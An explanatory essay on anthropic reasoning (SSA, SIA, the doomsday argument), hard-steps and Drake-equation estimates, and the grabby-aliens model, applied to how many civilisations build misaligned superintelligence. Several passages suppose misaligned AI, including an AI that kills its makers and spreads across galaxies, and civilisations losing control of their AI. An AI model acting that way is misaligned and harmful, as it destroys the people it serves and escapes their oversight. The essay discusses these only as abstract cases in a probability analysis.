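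Brewer and colleagues give a version closer to astronomy. They consider a principle related to SIA, in which you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. In this version, Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell and starts by giving equal weight to each order of magnitude for how often life arises. Under this principle, her own existence alone should make her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

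A supporter of SIA can reply that the philosopher is reasoning just as Beauty does when she answers one third, but with larger numbers. If it's reasonable to favour two awakenings over one by two to one, it's unclear at what point the same reasoning should stop. Bostrom agrees that small and large cases don't differ in any relevant way, but takes this as a reason to reject SIA in both. People's intuitions about trillions of trillions of observers are probably not very reliable, so I don't think the story refutes SIA.

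SIA also has difficulty explaining why we see no other civilisations, since a universe full of them should be easier to notice. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) observes that supporters of SIA therefore need something that limits the number of observers or keeps them out of sight. One possibility is that civilisations are common but nearly always fail to expand, which would put the Great Filter ahead of us.

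### The doomsday argument

SSA has its own awkward consequence when observers learn their place in a sequence. Suppose, in the coin example, that civilisations can find out the order in which they arose, and ours was first. Being first was certain in the lonely universe and had a chance of one in 1,000 in the crowded one. Under SSA, the probability of the crowded universe therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/1,001.

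It is hard to accept SSA's starting point of even odds and reject this step. If we were number two or higher, we would know that the universe was crowded. Bostrom shows that when one finding would raise a probability, the opposite finding must lower it. Under SIA the probability also falls, but from 1,000/1,001 to 1/2, which seems much more sensible.

The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. You are among the first 200 billion. That was certain if the total is small, but had a chance of only one in 1,000 if it is large. Someone who had studied wars, diseases and every other known danger, and given the small total a probability of 1 per cent, should now raise that probability to about 91 per cent.

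Many people feel that this must be wrong, but few agree on why. Some object that a sample of one is too small to support such a conclusion. Bostrom replies that a single draw can be very strong evidence if one hypothesis makes its result a thousand times more likely than another does. Brewer and colleagues accept the argument but consider its effect fairly mild, because good independent evidence about the future can outweigh it.

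SIA makes the larger total 1,000 times more likely at the start, which exactly cancels the argument, as it cancelled the penalty in Hartle and Srednicki's Jupiter example. Bostrom suggests this may be the strongest point in SIA's favour, but still rejects the rule because of the presumptuous philosopher problem. He instead divides each observer's life into moments and lets the reference class vary from one moment to another. A civilisation that knows it is number one could then compare itself only with others that know the same about themselves. There is exactly one of those in either universe, so the odds stay even. However, two reasonable people with the same evidence can choose different reference classes and reach different conclusions.

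For anyone who accepts SSA with people as the reference class, the doomsday argument also depends on what we know about other civilisations. Bostrom imagines a million small ones, with 200 billion people each over their whole history, and a million large ones with 200 trillion each. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to belong to a large civilisation than to a small one, but only a thousandth of the people in a large civilisation are among its first 200 billion. The two effects cancel, leaving only the ordinary evidence about humanity's prospects. If nobody knows how many civilisations are small, being early is evidence that small ones are more common than we thought.

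*Against Self-Location* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that reason doesn't require anyone to adopt SSA or any similar rule in cases like these. It doesn't object to everyday uses, such as treating yourself as a random driver to predict which motorway lane moves faster, but it recommends caution about strong claims about the universe that depend on such a rule. That seems like good advice, given how much the answers above differ.

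### Deciding without choosing a rule

Armstrong avoids the dispute by asking what people should do instead of what they should believe. Suppose that every time Beauty wakes up, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory works out how much she should pay for it using only the coin's ordinary probability, a half, and what she cares about.

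If she cares about the total gained across all her awakenings, a purchase at price x counts twice after tails and once after heads. Her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. That is how someone who followed SIA would be expected to bet. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, her expected gain is

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

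and she should pay no more than 50 pence, as a follower of SSA would. Before the experiment starts, she can work out which policy she wants her later selves to follow and commit to it. She never needs a probability for which awakening she is in.

The same calculation works for the 1,000 civilisations. If each can buy a coupon that pays £1 in the crowded universe, someone who cares about total winnings should pay up to 1,000/1,001 of a pound, and someone who cares about average winnings should pay up to 50 pence. This view makes the presumptuous philosopher less strange. Someone who cares about the total can bet heavily on the larger universe because far more people win if the bet is right, without thinking that the larger universe is more likely.

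Here, the group whose average one cares about corresponds to the reference class. If Beauty averages over a very large population of other people as well as her own awakenings, the most she should pay rises from 50 pence to nearly two thirds of a pound. Similarly, adding outsiders to the reference class can push SSA towards SIA. Selfish people can reach either answer, depending on whether they would count an identical copy as themselves.

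These results are most secure when the people deciding are exact copies, who are bound to make the same choice, but alien civilisations are not copies of ours. Armstrong extends the theory to agents who differ, provided they act on the belief that their decisions are linked, which becomes true if they all hold it. This extension is much more speculative. The theory also doesn't estimate how many civilisations there are. It leaves the coin at even odds, which is fine for placing a bet but less helpful for finding out what is true.

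### From evolved intelligence to artificial intelligence

How hard it is to build AI might seem to be purely a question for engineers, but the selection effect matters there too. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both argued that since evolution produced human intelligence blindly, human engineers should be able to produce it deliberately. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out one version of the argument roughly as follows:

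1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is not very hard for evolution.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Step 2 is the weak point. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life with one where it develops on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Every civilisation in either universe finds that evolution produced its ancestors. In the second universe, that happened by extraordinary luck, and engineers who copied evolution's methods would almost certainly fail.

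Another version of the argument is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could be much more efficient than evolution, though nobody knows by how much. But if intelligence evolves on only about one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets, they would have to repeat the simulation too many times for this to be feasible.

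Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence doesn't help us decide between a universe where intelligence evolves easily and one where it rarely does, as long as each is big enough to contain at least one such being. Under SIA, our existence almost conclusively favours the universe where intelligence evolves easily, because it has about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us. Even if all other evidence favoured the other universe by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily.

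SIA doesn't imply that intelligence is as easy as possible. Only observers with our evidence count, and we find ourselves on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, with no sign of other civilisations in the sky. If intelligence usually appeared much faster, fewer civilisations would see what we see. SIA also greatly raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation, since simulated people with our evidence could vastly outnumber real ones. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some readers will object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence, and they turn to what biology can show without SIA.

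### Why octopuses are better evidence than humans

Observers must find that their own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but they need not find that any other lineage on their planet did. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to navigate by sound. Suppose that, before looking, we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers. Humans could exist without it, so finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1.

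The same reasoning applies to intelligence in other animals. Chimpanzees are poor evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because they share recent ancestors with us, and those ancestors had to be fairly intelligent for us to exist. Octopuses are much better evidence, because their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools.

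Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also intelligent. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Evolution seems to have reached complex learning and tool use several times from a very simple starting point, so this step probably does not require extraordinary luck.

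There are several ways in which it could still mislead us:

- The brains of these animals may work in ways that don't scale up. A chess program can beat any human at chess and be useless for everything else.
- All of these animals live on Earth. If its geology or its position in the Solar System is unusually favourable, they all benefited from the same luck.
- They also share ancestors. Nervous systems may have evolved only once on Earth, so they could be very improbable, and the worm-like ancestor may have had some less obvious feature that made later intelligence possible.
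- None of these animals has reached the human level, so a very hard step could lie between crows and us.

The lack of a second human-level species on Earth is weaker evidence for a hard last step than it looks. Humans have driven many species extinct and have become the dominant tool users. If the first technological species usually prevents others from developing, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if the last step is easy. The timing of events in Earth's history gives further clues about hard steps, but using them requires a separate model.

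### How many civilisations could build AI

The animal evidence bears on both N, the number of civilisations that reach the human stage, and b, the fraction of those that build superintelligence, but only from the point where nervous systems exist. It makes it less likely that intelligence is a fluke that neither evolution nor engineers could repeat, but it does little to show how many planets evolve nervous systems in the first place. N could therefore be tiny even if b is close to one.

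Humanity's progress in AI is more direct evidence about b than evolution is, and much of it came after Shulman and Bostrom's paper. It is also less biased by selection effects, because a species can wonder about aliens long before it has computers. Some bias remains because a species is more likely to ask about misaligned superintelligence once it has started to build capable AI. Applying the evidence to other species also assumes that humans are not unusually good at engineering.

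The two rules also differ on the misalignment rate, m, though only for some reference classes. Suppose that every human-stage civilisation builds superintelligence, and that m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose also that each civilisation with an aligned AI goes on to have 1,000 times as many people as it had up to the human stage, while the others have no more people. If the reference class is everyone who ever lives, the share of people who live no later than the human stage is 1/901 when m is 0.1 and 1/101 when m is 0.9. Under SSA, finding ourselves this early raises the probability that m is 0.9 from 50 to about 90 per cent.

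If each misaligned superintelligence instead contains as many minds as an aligned civilisation has people, and those minds belong in the class, the share is 1/1,001 in both cases and the probability stays at 50 per cent. It also stays there under SIA, whichever minds count, because every civilisation passes through the human stage before its AI succeeds or fails. (This ignores the possibility that expanding civilisations prevent later ones from arising.)

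## How many civilisations reach the human stage

The evidence from crows and octopuses doesn't cover the earlier steps towards the human stage, which probably matter more for N, the number of civilisations that reach it. Nobody has observed any of those steps on another planet. Researchers have tried to estimate N either by guessing how likely each step is or by using the dates when the steps happened on Earth and when humans appeared in the history of the universe.

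### Multiplying best guesses

The standard way to guess at each step is the Drake equation, which usually has seven factors. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) points out that the equation can produce almost any number, depending on the assumptions. Most people who use it put in a single best guess for each factor. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that this is largely why it seems so puzzling that we see no other civilisations.

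"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with a simple example. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and all anyone knows about each factor is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. On that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it had none would be 3.7 × 10<sup>-44</sup>.

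Sandberg and colleagues then drew each factor at random from its range, many times. The galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of the draws. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a few crowded galaxies accounted for much of that, and the median was only about nine. Using best guesses treats all nine factors as if they were known exactly.

Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 per cent of them are above 100. Sandberg and colleagues split these estimates into their factors and recombined the factors at random. The median result was 100, but there was a 30 per cent chance of less than one civilisation in the galaxy, and a 10 per cent chance of so few that we would be alone in the observable universe.

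They also made their own estimate, with these ranges:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Times life starts per habitable planet | Median of one, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
| Fraction of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
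| Fraction of intelligent species that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

For every factor except the origin of life, each order of magnitude within the range is equally likely. The range for the origin of life is enormous because nobody knows how much had to come together by chance. Suppose chance had to assemble one particular chain of RNA, a molecule built from four kinds of unit. Each extra unit would make this four times less likely, so 50 extra units would make it about 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely. A small uncertainty about the chain's length can therefore leave us uncertain by many orders of magnitude about how often life starts.

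With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities for various kinds of evidence that nobody is out there:

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 per cent | 38 per cent |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53 per cent | 39 per cent |
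| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57 per cent | 42 per cent |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6 per cent | 85 per cent |

Failed searches for signals do little to change estimates of how many civilisations reach the human stage. The absence of alien settlers lowers those estimates a lot, but only if civilisations would normally spread and we would notice that they had.

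The 50 orders of magnitude are a judgement, and most of the result comes from them. Even with every other factor set to its most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is still 32 per cent. Someone with a good chemical theory of how life starts could reject these figures, but nobody has one yet.

The wide range also affects where the Great Filter probably lies. The estimated number of civilisations is a product of several factors, and when a lack of evidence for others lowers that estimate, the most uncertain factor falls furthest. In this model, the absence of settlers cuts the median estimate of the fraction of planets with life from 0.64 to 3 × 10<sup>-38</sup>, while the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime stays at about a million years. The absence of settlers is then mostly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence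 that civilisations are short-lived. According to Sandberg and colleagues, that conclusion could change if we knew the factors in our past to within seven orders of magnitude.

By contrast, *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumes that complex life always develops on an Earth-like planet and uses the lack of contact to estimate how long civilisations last. If they last between about 5,000 and 100,000 years, several could exist in the galaxy without ever finding each other. This is a reasonable conclusion given the assumption, but assuming that complex life always develops means that civilisations' lifetimes have to explain much more of the lack of contact.

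All these figures count civilisations at a single moment, so N is higher. If each lasts a million years, an average of 0.3 at any moment means about 3,000 have arisen over ten billion years. The correction is large in a galaxy where life is fairly common, but it hardly matters if life starts on one planet in 10<sup>38</sup>.

### Carter's hard steps

We can learn about the biological steps from the dates of events on Earth, without a theory of each step. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to a coincidence that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983. The Sun burns steadily for about ten billion years in total, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. The evolution of animals seems to have little to do with the life cycle of stars, so the two could easily have taken very different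 lengths of time.

If evolution usually needed much less time to produce intelligence than a star provides, humans should have appeared when the Sun was young. Carter concluded that it usually needs much more. In that case, most planets run out of time before intelligence evolves, and on the few that don't, it tends to arrive late. This is an observation selection effect, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved in time.

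Carter's model describes the path to intelligence as a series of steps that must happen in order. A step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than T, the time for which the planet stays habitable. The chance that one such step happens in time is about T/a, where a is its average waiting time. For n hard steps, the chance that all of them happen in time is about

T<sup>n</sup> / (n! × a<sub>1</sub> × a<sub>2</sub> × … × a<sub>n</sub>)

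The n! (n factorial, or 1 × 2 × … × n) is there because only one of the possible orders will do.

Suppose a planet is habitable for five billion years and needs three steps, with average waiting times of 50, 100 and 200 billion years. The formula gives it a chance of 5<sup>3</sup>/(6 × 50 × 100 × 200), or about one in 50,000. If the planet stayed habitable for twice as long, its chance would be about eight times higher, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.

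On the rare planets that complete all three steps within the window, each step takes about 1.25 billion years on average, and about 1.25 billion years are left at the end. The averages are equal even though one step is four times harder than another. A step that would take 50 billion years on average is about equally likely to happen in any year of the window, and so is one that would take 200 billion. If all three happen, their dates are therefore like three points placed at random along a line, which divide it into four parts of equal average length.

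The dates are therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were. If the third step took 200 trillion years on average instead of 200 billion, success would be a thousand times rarer, but the typical dates on successful planets would be the same. So even with a perfect fossil record, we could not work out N this way.

It can still give a rough value of n. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) puts Earth's habitable window at about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left. If the remaining time is one of n + 1 roughly equal parts, n is about 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and treating that interval as one part instead gives 12.5. The paper's middle estimate is at least six. Carter originally thought there were only one or two hard steps, because he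 assumed Earth would remain habitable for about as long as the Sun burns steadily. After climate models cut the remaining time to around a billion years, he returned to the question in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and almost no cell gets them all. But a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and around 40 per cent of people develop cancer. Similarly, intelligence could be extremely unlikely to evolve on any given planet and still appear many times in a large universe.

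### Were the steps really hard?

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates how hard the steps are likely to be. Most earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number and estimated how long each step takes on average. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They started by assuming that the average time for each could be anything from a few minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then updated on when the transitions happened on Earth, correcting for the fact that observers only see a planet where all of them happened in time.

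With three transitions (life, complex cells and intelligence), the results were as follows:

| Chance that an Earth-like planet produces intelligence in time | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Less than 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> | 49 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Less than 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 per cent | 70 per cent |

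At one chance in 10<sup>24</sup>, we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

The dates have this effect because they rule out short waiting times but not long ones. A transition that took a billion years on Earth almost certainly doesn't take ten million years on average. But it could take a trillion years or a trillion trillion, since anyone who exists to check will find that it happened in time. The exact percentages therefore depend on the longest waiting time the model allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap the average wait for each step at about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence arises on more than one Earth-like planet in ten. They consider a cap that low unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. That seems right, but it also means that the 70 per cent depends heavily on a limit nobody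 can justify very precisely.

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They consider five candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They accept that these are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as Carter's model predicts. They mainly object to the assumption that a step must be improbable if it happened only once.

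They give several other reasons why a step might seem to have happened only once. The first species to manage it may take all the available space and food, so latecomers never get started. That species may also change the planet in ways that prevent a repeat. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen and later filled it with oxygen. Or the step may have happened several times, and only one of the resulting lineages survived.

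Plants show how easily we could miss a second occurrence. Over a billion years ago, a complex cell absorbed a bacterium that could photosynthesise, and all land plants descend from that merger. Biologists long treated it as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of photosynthetic *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If photosynthetic *Paulinella* had died out long ago, we would almost certainly not know it had existed.

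Mills and colleagues attribute humanity's late arrival to conditions on Earth. Complex animals need a lot of oxygen, and Earth's air has had enough for humans only for roughly the last 800 million years. Evolution may have produced each new kind of life fairly promptly once conditions allowed it. In that case, most planets that go through similar changes might produce something like humans, and the Milky Way could have had millions of human-stage civilisations.

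Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. In their model, vertebrates could not move onto land until oxygen levels were high enough, and intelligence could not evolve until they had. This made faster rates more plausible, but the probability that intelligence arises on fewer than one such planet in 10<sup>12</sup> was still over 60 per cent. They add that any rival theory has to explain why the environmental changes took about as long as the Sun's lifetime. One possibility is that the star influences their timing, for instance through the formation of the ozone layer.

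Mills and colleagues seem to be right about uniqueness, at least for the later steps, where evidence from other animals supports them. But this doesn't help much with the origin of life, which is the most uncertain step. Our observations are consistent with life having started several times on Earth, and also with it needing a coincidence that happens on one in 10<sup>30</sup> planets. Mills and colleagues present their view as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. A single extremely hard step is enough to make N tiny, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could be right that civilisations are rare even if Mills and colleagues are right about every other step.

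The most informative discovery would be a second, independent origin of life or of complex cells, because it would rule out very long average waits for that step. Evidence that life appeared within five million years of Earth becoming habitable would also rule them out for the origin of life. Older fossils of complex cells would help little, because even if they were three billion years old, the average wait for complex cells could still be over a trillion years.

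### Grabby aliens

We can't tell from the dates on Earth how hard the steps were, but humanity's date in the history of the universe might be a clue. Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that we seem to be very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. If six hard steps are necessary, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation than one that stays habitable for five billion. So if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. In most versions of the calculation where planets can last for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the first 1 per cent of civilisations.

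Hanson and colleagues suggest that some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand very fast, take over everything they reach and prevent new civilisations from arising there. If grabby civilisations will fill the universe within the next several billion years, no new civilisation can arise after that. The civilisations that would otherwise have appeared in a trillion years will then never exist, so it is less strange that we appeared this early.

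Three numbers define the model:

- The power n describes how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time. The chance that a region the size of a galaxy has produced one by time t is (t/k)<sup>n</sup>, unless another civilisation gets there first. This is Carter's rule applied to a larger region. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value and treat anything from three to 12 as plausible.
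- The constant k sets how common grabby civilisations are. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a random pick from all the dates on which grabby civilisations begin. Humanity doesn't have to become grabby for this to work, as long as it could and isn't unusual in its timing.
- The third number is the speed at which all of them expand.

Hanson and colleagues estimate how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we don't see any. In the model, such civilisations already hold a large part of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we should see vast altered regions, most of them much larger in the sky than the full Moon. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light that would reveal them. They would then already hold most of the places from which they could be seen, and we would not exist if Earth were one of those places.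 Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with what we see, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is more than half that of light.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years.

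These estimates cover only civilisations that expand, so they constrain N × q, where q is the probability that a civilisation expands. To get N, one has to divide by q, which the model doesn't estimate. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, with a power of six, q has to be below about one in 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way. Before we should expect one to be active there now, q has to be below about one in ten million, even if civilisations last for a million years. Anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of expanding and is typical in this respect should therefore expect that no other civilisation has existed in the galaxy so far.

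### Doubts about the deadline

The earliness puzzle depends on whether planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable. These planets must orbit close to their stars to stay warm, which exposes them to flares and can leave one side permanently facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these conditions rule out only life like ours, and that oceans, for example, would protect their inhabitants from most of them.

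However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same facts. They argue that if we are typical of intelligent life and don't orbit a small red star, something probably makes such stars less suitable by a factor of more than 10,000. If so, humanity is not especially early, and no deadline is needed. Both explanations assume that we are typical, and the one with fast-moving aliens isn't obviously better. Astronomers could help decide between them by finding out whether planets of red stars keep their atmospheres.

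The argument is also somewhat inconsistent about which planets it compares Earth with. The estimate of six hard steps comes from comparing Earth with other planets that are habitable for about five billion years, while the earliness puzzle compares humanity with civilisations on every kind of planet. If we use the first group throughout, we aren't very early, because stars like the Sun will mostly have formed and died within a few tens of billions of years. If we use the second, it would be very surprising to find ourselves on Earth if there were many hard steps and long-lived planets, and the deadline only partly solves that problem. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can last for more than about 20 billion years and there are more than about four hard steps, fewer than a tenth of the civilisations that exist by now should have a star as young as the Sun. They suggest that there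 may be fewer hard steps, or that life may have begun on an older planet and later travelled to Earth.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that expansion is easy to see. Machines might spread from star to star without changing how galaxies look from a distance. Hanson and colleagues allow for something like this. Even if the changes are subtle, their model can still estimate how common grabby civilisations are, provided we would know if we were inside one's territory. But the empty-looking sky would no longer be evidence that these civilisations expand quickly, and astronomers could look for the faint circular borders of their territories.

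### Olson's estimate under SIA

Hanson and colleagues apply a form of the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) when they use today's date. Olson, whose earlier work inspired their model, also tried the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which assigns higher probability to universes with more civilisations like ours.

In Olson's model, α is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear in empty space, and v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The fraction of the universe that is still unclaimed today is

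e<sup>−αv³s</sup>

where s is a constant of about 1,268 (in cubic billions of light years times billions of years) that reflects how much space and time an expansion could have reached us from. SIA gives each value of α extra weight for two reasons that pull in opposite directions. A universe with more expanding civilisations presumably has more human-stage ones as well, which favours a high α. But we live in unclaimed space, and a high α leaves little of it.

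Olson starts by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude of the rate α. After the update, the average value of α is 1/(v³s), and on average half of the universe is already occupied. The update narrows a practically unlimited range to a few orders of magnitude. The limits of the starting range matter little, because SIA gives almost no weight to very low rates and our own existence rules out very high ones.

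The chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth is then 1 − v³, which is about 88 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Nobody has searched thoroughly at such distances, so we can't conclude much from not having noticed one.

### Comparing the estimates

The estimates are easier to compare when they all refer to a region the size of the observable universe. For the first three rows of the table, this means multiplying the Milky Way figures by ten billion, the ratio Sandberg and colleagues use. Hanson and colleagues' galaxy density implies about 850 billion galaxies in such a region, most much smaller than ours. Dividing that total by the number of galaxies each grabby civilisation ends up with gives the number of grabby civilisations.

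| Estimate | What it counts | Number in a region the size of the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, published guesses recombined | Civilisations detectable at one moment | Median of a trillion, with a 10 per cent chance of less than one |
| Sandberg and colleagues, their own ranges | Civilisations detectable at one moment | Median of three billion, with a 38 per cent chance of less than one |
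| Sandberg and colleagues, after seeing no settlers | Civilisations detectable at one moment | Median of about 10<sup>-24</sup>, with an 85 per cent chance of less than one |
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, three transitions | Planets that ever produce intelligence | About a 70 per cent chance of less than one |
| Hanson and colleagues | Expanding civilisations, once the universe is full | About 28,000 to 8.5 million |
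| Olson, using SIA, at 90 to 50 per cent of the speed of light | New expanding civilisations per billion years in unclaimed space, at the peak rate | About 460 to 2,700 |

The estimates in the third row and the last two rows are enormously far apart, but they differ much less for our own galaxy. Hanson and colleagues' model has only about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, so the Milky Way would almost certainly have no other. The estimates differ mainly over what lies hundreds of millions of light years away. Sandberg and colleagues leave most of the probability on life being extraordinarily rare, in which case neighbours at that distance are unlikely too. Hanson and colleagues assume that the date of humanity's appearance is evidence of competition, which requires neighbours close enough to arrive within a few billion years.

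Much of the remaining difference comes from which rule we use to reason about our own existence. Suppose we give a 38 per cent probability to a universe where regions this large contain an average of one ten-billionth of a human-stage civilisation, and 62 per cent to an equally vast one where they contain an average of 1,000. Under SSA, with human-stage civilisations as the reference class, our existence doesn't change these odds, so there is a good chance that nobody else is within reach. Under SIA, the second universe becomes about 16 trillion times more likely than the first. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that SIA would also reverse their conclusion, but they reject SIA, mainly because of its other strange consequences.

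Under SSA, the answer depends more on whether the planets of red stars suit advanced life. If they do, a deadline is one of the few remaining explanations for our early date, and expanding neighbours become likely. If they are barren, our date needs no special explanation, and the case for neighbours is much weaker.

None of these methods can detect a civilisation that never expands, whether it dies out, chooses to stay where it is or loses control of an AI that doesn't expand either. If one in 10,000 human-stage civilisations expands (q = 0.0001), Hanson and colleagues' figures imply between about 280 million and 85 billion human-stage civilisations in a region the size of the observable universe. If half of them expand, the figures imply at most 17 million. The number of misaligned superintelligences could therefore vary by a factor of thousands without any change in the number of expanding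 civilisations.

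## How many human-stage civilisations go on to expand

Nobody has observed a civilisation expand or fail to expand, so most estimates of the expansion probability, q, are guesses about technology and motives. An argument from 2010 is based instead on the evidence that we exist and that nobody seems to have reached us. If the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is right, this evidence suggests that q is much lower than most people would guess.

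### What counts as expanding

A low q can have any cause, harmful or harmless. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) includes civilisations voluntarily giving up technology among the possible causes.

An AI that kills its makers and then spreads across galaxies counts towards q just as its makers would have if they had spread instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), a detailed simulation of how civilisations arise and spread, treats such an AI the same way.

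A civilisation's choice to stay at home may not reliably prevent expansion. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so many civilisations with very different aims would have a reason to expand. One comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* adds that a civilisation will expand almost immediately even if only some of its members want to. A decision to stay at home therefore has to bind every member for as long as the civilisation lasts.

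### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argues that most of the Great Filter is probably in our future. Her illustration has three possible worlds, each with three planets. In every world exactly one planet produces an expanding civilisation, because the empty sky shows that this is rare but not that it is impossible. The worlds differ in where the other two planets get stuck:

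| Where the filter is | Planets that reach simple life | Planets that reach the human stage | Planets that expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Before expansion | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the three worlds start out equally likely. SIA weights each world by its total number of observers, which gives 3:5:7 if every planet contributes one observer at each stage it reaches. We are at the human stage, as are 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of the observers in the three worlds respectively, and multiplying by these shares gives 1:1:3. The probability that the filter is ahead of us therefore rises from 1/3 to 3/5. With a million planets instead of three, and still only one that expands, the ratio would be 1:1:1,000,000.

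The argument works because the total filter has a minimum size. If little of it is in the past, many planets reach the human stage, and something must then stop nearly all of them from expanding. SIA favours a weak past filter because more civilisations like ours would then exist, so it also favours a strong future filter.

Xu and Shulman (2021) give a two-step version in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. Suppose one star in ten billion produces an expanding civilisation. The chance that a star produces a human-stage civilisation is then between one in ten billion and 1, and we start by treating each order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. SIA makes each order of magnitude ten times as probable as the one below it. This gives a probability of about 90 per cent that more than one star in ten produces a human-stage civilisation, in which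 case fewer than one in a billion of those civilisations expands.

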